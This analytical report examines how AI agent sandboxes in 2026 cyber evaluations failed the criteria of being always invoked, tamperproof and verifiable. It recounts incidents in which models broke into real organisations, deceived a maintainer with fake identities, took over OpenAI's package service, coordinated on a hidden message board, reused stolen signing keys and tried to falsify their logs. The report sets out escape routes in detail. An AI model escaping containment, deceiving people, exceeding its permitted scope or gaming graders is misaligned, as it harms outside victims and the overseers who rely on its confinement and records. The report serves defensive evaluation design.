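Li and colleagues used five verdicts. An operating-system mechanism is "isomorphic" if the agent has it in essentially the same form, and "missing" if they found no counterpart. It is "mutated" if it exists but works differently, as when a model chooses which task runs next. "Novel" covers problems that operating systems do not have. A mechanism is "degraded" if the function exists but its protection depends on the model's compliance, or on a check that another route bypasses. Of the mechanisms, 11 were isomorphic, 26 were degraded and 65 were missing. They consider "degraded"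 the most dangerous verdict because the system appears to be protected. Someone who knows that a control is missing can compensate for it.

They judge prompt rules inadequate for reasons that follow Anderson's criteria. A prompt rule is not always invoked, because the model may not follow it. It is not tamperproof, because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the web pages and files it is supposed to govern, and their contents can override it. It is not verifiable, because its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect well enough to predict.

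The same table rates sandboxes on the host as fully meeting all three criteria, which seems generous. Li and colleagues count a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance. Anderson also wanted proof that the mechanism applying the policy was correct, which is hard to provide for an ordinary container because it relies on a very large kernel.

Documentation often did not make clear whether a limit was in the code or only in the prompt, so Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. Every run began in a fresh container with no route to the internet, and all three products used the same OpenAI model.

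In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the risky action directly, which showed whether the software would stop it regardless of what a model decided. In others, the model chose what to do. The researchers judged the result from the state of the container, because a tool's report might be wrong. They counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the script or model had attempted it.

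The scripted runs often exposed gaps that the real model did not use. In one experiment, all three products allowed a command to reach an internal host, although two of them had web tools that checked for such hosts. The real model reached the host in all five runs with Codex CLI and one of five with Gemini CLI, but it never tried with Claude Code. Anyone who saw only the Claude Code runs might have concluded that the product blocked the connection.

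Another experiment tested whether an agent would overwrite a change someone else had just made to a file. Only one product had a tool that checked for this, yet the real model preserved the other person's change in all 99 valid runs, by rereading the file or appending to it. This behavior made up for the missing check in the other products, but a different model might not behave the same way.

Of the 25 mechanisms, 16 behaved as the written analysis had predicted, 7 needed a more precise description, and 2 were reclassified from missing to degraded. Most real-model conditions had only five runs, so even five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Another 84 verdicts rest on analysis alone, and the experimental results apply only to particular versions of three products. Li and colleagues studied protections inside the agent, so their counts do not measure how well an evaluator's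 outer sandbox would hold.

### How much declared limits help

Declared limits can still change behaviour a great deal. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compared three coding agents on 128 requests each, with and without a statement of what they were allowed to change. Without the statement, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with changes outside the scope, but none did when the statement was included. The agents also did their work better with the statement. For example, the share of Codex's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 34% to 99%.

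Zero violations in 128 runs is a strong result, but it is statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 2.3% for each agent. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that removed an explicit statement of scope from the prompt. Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

Those figures come from coding tasks. The pressure is greater when the agent cannot reach its goal without breaking the rule. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 hacking tasks in which the flag was always outside the permitted scope. Each model attempted each task with no restrictions, with a casual statement of scope, and with a formal one. An agent that submitted the flag after receiving a restriction must have broken it. When an agent did not submit the flag, a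 second model checked the transcript for violations.

The restrictions cut flag submissions from 81.1% of runs to 9.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 71.1% to 32.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But many agents crossed the boundary without submitting a flag, and in 46 runs they found the flag by a forbidden route but did not submit it. Counting all detected violations, the models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. These figures are probably somewhat too low, since a human check found that the second model reported too many violations.

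The formal statement, with headed lists of permitted and prohibited actions, did not consistently work better than the casual one. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that "formal wording is not an enforcement mechanism". They also note that their tasks are the worst case, because most real tasks have a legitimate solution. Some evaluations come close to that worst case, however. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

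Declared limits can also lose their effect during a run. In re-runs of one case, Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope shortly before the point where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. The model stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the start would have been followed by a great deal of text that could weaken its effect.

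The largest reduction was in a test OpenAI created after the Hugging Face incident, which measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside the task during ExploitGym. OpenAI reported that the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline with the production harness and system prompt of either ChatGPT or Codex. The baseline was a lightweight, generic prompt of the kind OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

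OpenAI described the Codex experiments as preliminary and reported ratios without the underlying rates. It also changed the harness and the prompt together. A production harness may offer different tools or require approval for some actions, so the prompt's wording may not account for the whole effect, though a hundredfold reduction would still be valuable.

### A small rate over many runs

Whether a hundredfold reduction is enough depends on the number of runs. If each run has a probability p of a breach, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n runs is

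P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an illustration, take the share of runs in AISI's range test that included unsanctioned actions, which was 10 of 122, or 8.2%. A hundredfold cut gives p = 0.00082. Over 1,000 runs,

P = 1 − (0.99918)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56

The chance of at least one breach is still about 56%. Without the reduction, an evaluator would reach a similar risk after ten runs. To keep the chance below 5% at the reduced rate, the evaluator would have to stop after 62 runs. Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 runs would require reducing the original rate more than 8,000-fold.

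The calculation combines figures from different settings, so it is not a forecast. AISI's agents had open internet access, and most of the unsanctioned actions came from one Anthropic model. OpenAI measured a different behaviour in its own models. The real rate in other tests may be much lower. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in July. Even at that low rate, real intrusions occurred because there were so many runs.

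Breaches may also cluster. In AISI's test, some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. For a given average rate, clustering makes a batch of runs more likely to have no breaches, but a batch with one breach is likely to have several.

By contrast, a network block that covers every route and works correctly stops every attempt, however many runs there are. If the block has a gap, every run has the same gap, and more runs give agents more chances to find it. A clear statement of scope can reduce the number of agents that look for a gap, but the evaluator still has to find out whether one exists.

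## Whether every route out passes a check (always invoked)

To find a gap, an evaluator has to list every channel, meaning everything through which the agent can affect something else, and work out what checks each one. The command line is an obvious channel, but others are easy to leave out because nobody thinks of them as connections or because another team runs them.

A diagram makes the criterion easier to apply. The evaluator draws a point for the agent, for every program, machine and service near it, and for everything outside the scope. The evaluator then draws an arrow from one point to another if the first can cause the second to do something, and erases each arrow that has a check on it. The constraint meets the criterion if no remaining chain of arrows leads from the agent to anything outside the scope. The diagram shows where the checks are, but the evaluator still has to find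 out whether they block the right things.

| Channel | Where it can lead | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | Any address the sandbox can reach | A network gate outside the sandbox |
| Browser | Websites, including forms that create accounts or send messages | The same gate, or the harness if the browser runs there |
| Name lookup | Lookup servers on the internet | A local lookup server that answers only for permitted names |
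| Package service | Public registries, and anything else the service can reach | Limits on the service's own connections |
| Model interface | The provider's servers and any tools it runs | The harness and the provider's settings |
| Shared storage | Later runs, and anyone who opens the files | Separate storage for each run |
| Other agents | Everything those agents can reach | The checks on each of those agents |

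OpenAI's agents got out through the package service on their way to Hugging Face. Name lookup, which turns a domain name into a network address, gets less attention. A lookup server that does not recognise a name queries other servers on the internet, so a sandbox without web access may still be able to send small amounts of data outside.

Lookups can also bring information in. In AISI's range test, agents could see a record of recent lookups that included several common outside services. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's study of its own incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 whether a software developer it had targeted was real. The model cited those lookups as evidence that the developer belonged to the exercise. The developer was in fact a stranger, with no particular connection to the lookups.

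An agent may learn a lot this way even if it never sends anything out. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Activity on each channel also needs to be recorded. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper on containment written during the summer's incidents, recommends that evaluators keep enough network data and transcripts to promptly spot violations of scope or egress rules. Two of that summer's cases, at Irregular and at AISI, involved a channel to the internet that had no check on it.

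### The open connection at Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It began the search on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by July 24. The search covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems, and four of those six involved the same company.

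All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks in environments built by Irregular, the testing contractor. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag, and told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. The models had their usual safety training but ran without misuse classifiers.

In the first incident, the name Irregular had made up for its fictional target matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke into it. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents. In its September reassessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk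 and deleted records.

In the second case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python Package Index for its fictional target to install. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to reach its database.

The third involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. The model could not reach its simulated target, so it looked for alternatives online, scanned about 9,000 of them and broke into one company's application.

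Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations before it published its report on July 30. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

The first search was incomplete. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set from other environments that also had internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cyber security, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as severe.

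Anthropic had to work out from the transcripts which environments had been online. A reliable list of channels for each environment would have shown this directly, and the first search would have included the January incident.

Looking for an open connection by watching what agents do is also slow. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from August, put the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and most occurred late in a run, after hundreds of turns. Ordinary monitoring tools were little help because they flagged most of the legitimate hacking too. Suppose a reviewer had read a random fraction f of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts. The chance of picking at least one of the six is about

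P = 1 − (1 − f)⁶

For P to reach 95%, f has to be about 0.39, so the reviewer would have to read around 55,000 transcripts. Each run in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. If an engineer had tried to open an outside web page from the sandbox before the first run, they would probably have found the fault in a minute.

### When the targets looked real

The models had some evidence that they were on the real internet, and they responded to it differently.

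Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway.

Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine authorities behind the sites' security certificates, and partly because the clocks showed 2026. When security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

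The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it noticed that a machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unconnected to the task. It decided that the target was real and stopped without prompting.

In July Anthropic gave this last case as a reason for "cautious optimism", because the newest of the three models had behaved best. The September reassessment weakened that argument, because the model continued the attack in most of the new runs when researchers restarted it from points in the same transcript. Anthropic acknowledged that the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

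### Four developers and one contractor

On July 29 Irregular notified OpenAI, another customer, that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated. The prompt had again stated that the models had no internet access, and the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. OpenAI reported that a model broke into the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate it. According to Irregular's investigation, there was no impact beyond the site's own data.

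On August 5 Meta disclosed a similar incident involving its model Muse Spark 1.1. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service. In September, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quoted on an AI blog, Google confirmed that Gemini had gained access to three outside systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Gemini got into two of the three with publicly exposed credentials.

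Irregular said in its post that the public disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". It focused on the fictional company sharing a name with a real one. Its engineers normally check for this, but the domain was little known and they missed it. Several customers' models then attacked the site. Irregular's instructions had given the models internal addresses for the simulated target, and the great majority of runs kept to those addresses.

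This does not fit well with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each came from a different fictional scenario. Only one depended on the name. Irregular also said it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google's confirmation came about a month later, so the post may not cover that case.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that Irregular never gave a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular had offered three different explanations for the matching name: its staff might have made a mistake, the domain might have been too obscure to find, or someone might have registered it after the test was designed. He also complained that outside readers could not check anything in the post.

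The open connection matters more than the explanation for the name. On a closed network, a model that tried to visit the real company's site would have got an error. Checking names more carefully would make this accident rarer, but new domains appear constantly, and the models in Anthropic's other incidents found victims without being led to them by a name.

### Who was supposed to check the connection

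Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but neither company's account explains what each had assumed. Anthropic says its own evaluation prompt stated that there was no internet access, while the network was part of Irregular's environment and was not run by Anthropic.

An open connection may not have looked wrong to Irregular's staff. The company considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests, since real attackers use the internet. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations, and different experiments use different settings, so staff could easily mistake a connection that should be closed for one a customer wanted open, unless somebody had written down which was which. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions and agree on them with the customer.

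Anthropic said that both companies had measures available that could have caught the problem, including validating every internet access path beforehand, monitoring logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. When two organisations can each perform a check, each may assume that the other has done it. The prompt may have made this more likely, because anyone at either company who read it would have seen a plain statement that the environment was offline.

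The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate failures by models. The involvement of other developers supports that view. A contractor's mistake can affect every customer that uses the same environment, and a customer that sees only its own results cannot know that the others have the same problem. But any of the developers could have discovered the open connection by asking for evidence that it was closed.

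They had a particular reason to ask, because each had agreed to let its models run with reduced safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that testing without classifiers is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. It said the classifiers on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. Removing them made Irregular's network the main protection for everyone outside the test.

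In a letter dated August 7, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta's chief executive questions that raised doubts about the company's sandboxing and anomaly detection, and about how it authorises reduced safeguards during evaluations. Meta may not have been able to answer the sandboxing questions from its own records, since the sandbox belonged to Irregular. However, a developer could make its decision to reduce safeguards conditional on evidence about the sandbox.

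Anthropic said in July that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. By September it had set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### The open internet at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI opened the connection on purpose, but agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks. Whether opening it was justified depends partly on what the test was meant to measure.

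No mechanism checked requests against the list of systems in scope, so an agent could send the same kinds of request to a stranger's website as to a page with a tool it needed. Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all". That fairly describes their internet access, but AISI did use virtual machines to separate the agents from the rest of its own infrastructure, and it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

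Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in their combined 44 runs.

The actions formed a few connected groups, and most came from a single long effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The agent found an open-source project that it mistakenly believed was linked to the task, and proposed a malicious change to the project's code. It then created fake identities to endorse the change and pressure the maintainer. It also sent messages and files to real people, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to support the denial, timing the message to look independent.

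The maintainer refused the change. The person who gave the warning had suspected the code from the start and opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful, and that no technical barrier in those cases would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

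The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's first action included using an access token that another developer's model had left in public. Its second action was to put attack code aimed at software in the range on a server that anyone on the internet could reach. The attempt failed, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server.

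AISI had separated its agents from its other systems, but they could all write to one website, which served as shared storage between them. An evaluator who listed only internal connections would have missed this channel.

#### Why the agents went out of scope

AISI identified several contributing causes, including the difficulty of the range and a mistake in the prompt that, in a number of runs, led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the scope. The mistake does not explain every case, because some agents acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

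The lack of rules about internet use may also have contributed, since the agents had no instructions to avoid deceiving people or to take care around real ones. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, said in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the behaviour was "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but broke no explicit prohibition. He thought a better prompt might have prevented this deception, but that no prompt could rule out every misreading.

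AISI also admitted that, after judging the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a positive justification for internet access in each evaluation.

#### Detection and containment

The July 28 security alert concerned data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of traffic. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within the hour. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the people they had contacted.

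The monitor flagged an unusual kind of traffic but had no rule about which systems were in scope, so it could not identify most of the agents' actions over the previous three days as violations. AISI has since searched older records for behaviour it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI scanned around 40,000 transcripts, containing almost four million messages, in the first days after the incident.

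### The boundary around the institute's own systems

AISI emphasised that no agent had escaped from its sandbox. During these runs, no agent attacked the institute's own systems or tried to escape, so the incident did not test whether the sandbox would hold.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published a week before the incident, describes an earlier evaluation that had tested this by accident. A configuration error had made a cyber task impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and failed. AISI thought it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

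The agent had gone out through a permitted connection and tried to come back in from elsewhere. A check on traffic between the sandbox and its neighbours would have missed those requests. AISI's infrastructure was protected because it also had defences against requests from the internet. An evaluator who allows internet access therefore also has to treat the agent as a possible outside attacker, and add the routes into their own systems to the list of channels.

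One failed attempt is limited evidence of how strong those defences are. But AISI had defences around its own systems, while strangers on the internet had only whatever protection they had set up themselves.

### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Anthropic argued that the models had done what the task required, under a false belief that Anthropic's own prompt had given them. They had used an open connection and had not broken out of anything.

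This was a poor description of the runs with Opus 4.7, even on the facts available in July. A careful human tester who realised that the company was real would have asked for confirmation before going into its database.

The AISI case is stronger evidence against the July reading. AISI's agents were meant to use the internet, so they had not been told that they were offline. Mythos 5 still described the people it was deceiving as simulated, and a false statement about internet access cannot have caused the same behaviour in this test.

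Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much evidence would stop the model, Mythos 5. They took a summary of the run from just before the agent proposed the malicious code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued in a simulation for up to 50 turns. With about four added statements, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

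Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 all showed a similar gap. They often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question's wording. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

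In its September reassessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written. It named recklessness as a second form of misalignment, alongside biased reasoning. It still maintained that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

These two conclusions are compatible, because the open connection explains how the models could reach real systems and their alignment helps to explain what they did there. The second finding makes the first more important for someone designing a sandbox, since a check that works only when the model chooses to apply it is not always invoked. Opus 4.7 noticed that its target was real and did not stop, although an evaluator in July might have hoped that noticing would make a model stop.

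Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models may have had low rates partly because they suspected they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 rarely did.

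The reasons the models gave for not completing an attack bear more directly on containment. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several others mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a blocked connection or a website that would not let them create an account. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in these tests, but it might have gone further if the obstacles had been easier to overcome. For models that mostly cite practical obstacles, a network block may be the main thing that stops an attack.

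## Whether the agent can alter its own confinement (tamperproof)

A network block works only while the agent cannot change it, whether by editing the rules, logging in as an administrator or taking over the machine that runs the block.

### Controls within the agent's reach

An agent without the password to a control may still be able to alter it, because the control has to read input that comes from the agent. A firewall that compares addresses with a short list reads a few fixed fields in each packet. A package proxy has to interpret package names, version numbers, login details and archives in several formats, and it stores files for later use. A mistake in the code for any of these tasks may let the agent change what the proxy does.

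In a cyber evaluation, the evaluator asks the agent to find flaws in software, and the controls that confine the agent are also software. A model that is good at breaking the target will probably be good at breaking the controls. An evaluator testing whether a model can find unknown flaws therefore cannot safely assume that it will find none in the proxy or the sandbox. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that advanced models could reliably break out of containers with common configuration mistakes, although none solved its hardest scenarios.

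If a package service is the agent's only way out of the sandbox, it controls what leaves, so containment depends on the service as well as the firewall. To find out whether Lampson's rule of transitivity puts a service in the trusted computing base, an evaluator can assume that the service does whatever the agent tells it to and list what the agent could then reach. If the list includes anything out of scope, the trusted computing base includes the service, its operating system, the machine it runs on and every account that can administer it.

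### The package service at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first taken over a service of this kind. Each run in OpenAI's research environment had its own container, and separate network controls prevented the containers from connecting directly to the internet. The containers got packages through Artifactory, a commercial JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download them.

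In its first public statement about the incident, OpenAI described "a highly isolated environment" in which the only network access was for installing packages through the Artifactory proxy. That limit would hold only if the agents could not make the proxy do anything else.

OpenAI also intended to isolate agents in different runs from one another, but they all used the same service, Artifactory. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so agents could see that others were installing packages at the same time.

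Many workloads, OpenAI's term for individual training or evaluation jobs, logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. Horatau (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that these workloads ran in separate containers but appeared in Artifactory as a single user. A monitor can apply different rules to different subjects only if it can tell them apart, so Artifactory could not use the login to give an agent with a hacking task fewer permissions than an agent filling in a spreadsheet. The login also could not show which agent had made a request, and OpenAI could not revoke it for one agent without cutting off the others. If one agent found a way to raise the credential's permissions, every agent that held the credential could do the same.

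### From the first misuse to the intrusion

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory, a package service, on April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run needed web documents that it could not open, and it tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. Their shared credential already let them leave files there, so they exploited no vulnerability to do this.

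On May 26, agents exploited a vulnerability and reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and some of the disallowed internet access. But the people who led the response to the July outage did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

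On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run became administrators of Artifactory. They created accounts for themselves, and by June 29 they were running their own code inside the service. On-call staff could have ended this after the alert on June 27, but they let the run continue, and the agents kept control of Artifactory until it failed on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, brought a rebuilt version online on July 6 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The new version blocked the component through which the agents had gained administrator access and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. OpenAI also stopped giving new workloads the shared credential.

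Agents were back on the public internet just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. They set up a new message board the same day. Removing the shared credential did not prevent this, because the service accepted some writes without a login. On July 9 two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine beneath their container.

The message board grew quickly. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents had used it by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway.

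Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters (a group of machines managed as a unit). On July 13, other agents became administrators of the rebuilt Artifactory.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

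Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research network triggered its next monitoring alert on July 19. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, and on July 20 they found evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face. By then, agents had administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors. They had also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

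Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI made its role public on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* noted that the day before, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

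### The criterion that failed

The first internet access in May can be classified as a failure to be tamperproof. Artifactory was supposed to allow only package fetches, but its limits were part of a program that the agents could attack. A reader could also classify the access as a failure to be always invoked, because the outbound controls checked traffic from the containers, while the agents' requests left from Artifactory, along a transitive path. The failure to be tamperproof is clearer after June 26, because an administrator can change Artifactory's limits.

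If a route has no check, the evaluator can add one, but if agents have taken over an existing check, a stricter rule in the same place leaves them the same thing to attack. OpenAI's rebuild in July kept the same product in the same position, with its own connection to the internet. The rebuilt version had fewer known flaws and tighter settings, but the agents needed only one more flaw to compromise it.

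OpenAI emphasises that the flaws were previously unknown and that it had tested and validated the sandbox. Horatau considers this a routine design failure, in which OpenAI isolated the agents but left all of them able to reach a component with network access. Horatau also argues that designers of modern sandboxes assume someone will eventually break in, so they limit the damage in advance.

The facts support Horatau on the message board, which needed no unknown flaw, and on the position of the service. OpenAI is right that the agents had to find new vulnerabilities to get out through Artifactory, but its own report describes at least four separate vulnerabilities that agents found in this product in June and July, which is too many to treat the first as bad luck.

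JFrog drew a different lesson in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), which argues that repair speed is now the leading factor in security and reports that OpenAI had a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. Fast patches protect JFrog's other customers, who might otherwise face attackers with the same knowledge. They help an evaluator much less, because the agent that finds a flaw can use it before anyone else knows it exists. JFrog's August 5 update is closer to what the sequence of events suggests. It advises customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access, and mentions that the agents had used a leftover upload credential as shared memory.

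#### What one run leaves for the next

OpenAI started each run in its own container, which should have removed any changes made by earlier agents, but Artifactory kept its files between runs. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found a signing key there and the means to use it, and made themselves administrators without having to break in again.

Horatau blames the clean-up after the first compromise for leaving this material behind. OpenAI's dates suggest another explanation. Agents stole Artifactory's signing key on July 13, a week after the rebuild, and OpenAI did not detect the theft until July 19, so no clean-up of that theft could have begun before then.

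A control that many runs share also has to withstand the best attempt by any of them. If one agent in a thousand can take over the service, giving each run its own service would expose about one run in a thousand, while a shared service would expose every run as soon as one agent succeeded. The message board made this worse because agents that couldn't find flaws themselves could read how others had done it.

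#### Attempts to change the records

Agents also tried to alter the records of their own behaviour, mostly because they wrongly believed the automatic grader would read them. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, wrote that the team had not seen any agent successfully edit the source record.

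METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the examples were small tests. A log outside the sandbox can still contain false entries, because it records what the sandbox reports, and the agent may control those reports. Keeping the log out of the agent's reach protects it from later editing, but to detect a false report, the evaluator needs a second record from a source the agent does not control, such as a network gate outside the sandbox.

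### OpenAI's repairs

On July 20 OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It required every workload in the container environment to use a microVM, initially blocked outbound network access for all of them, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. It then began building a new architecture designed on the assumption that agents may compromise any single workload, service or machine.

| Repair | Failure it addresses | Criterion it serves |
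|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code | Agents took control of the machine beneath their container | Tamperproof |
| Two separate network layers, at the sandbox and at the cluster | The takeover of one service opened the internet | Tamperproof, and always invoked where one layer misses a route |
| Network controls that workloads and compromised services cannot modify | Agents created new openings in the network | Tamperproof |
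| No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk workloads | The package service could reach further than the agents | Always invoked |
| Regular attacks on the boundaries by OpenAI's own models | The boundary failed without anyone noticing | Verifiable, in part |

Virtual machines make it harder, but not impossible, for an agent to take over the host. In October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* listed the findings of the company's red-teaming agents, which attack its own defences. They included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

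Controls that workloads cannot modify therefore matter more. An agent with complete control of its virtual machine still has to obey network rules that are outside the machine and cannot be changed from inside it. On July 9, OpenAI's older outbound controls blocked a direct attempt by an agent that already had full control of its virtual machine.

As an exception to the ban on transitive access, high-risk workloads may use a cached internet service where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case, so the service presumably still has a route to the internet, much as Artifactory did. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can reach, and this service would have to meet the same standard as the network controls.

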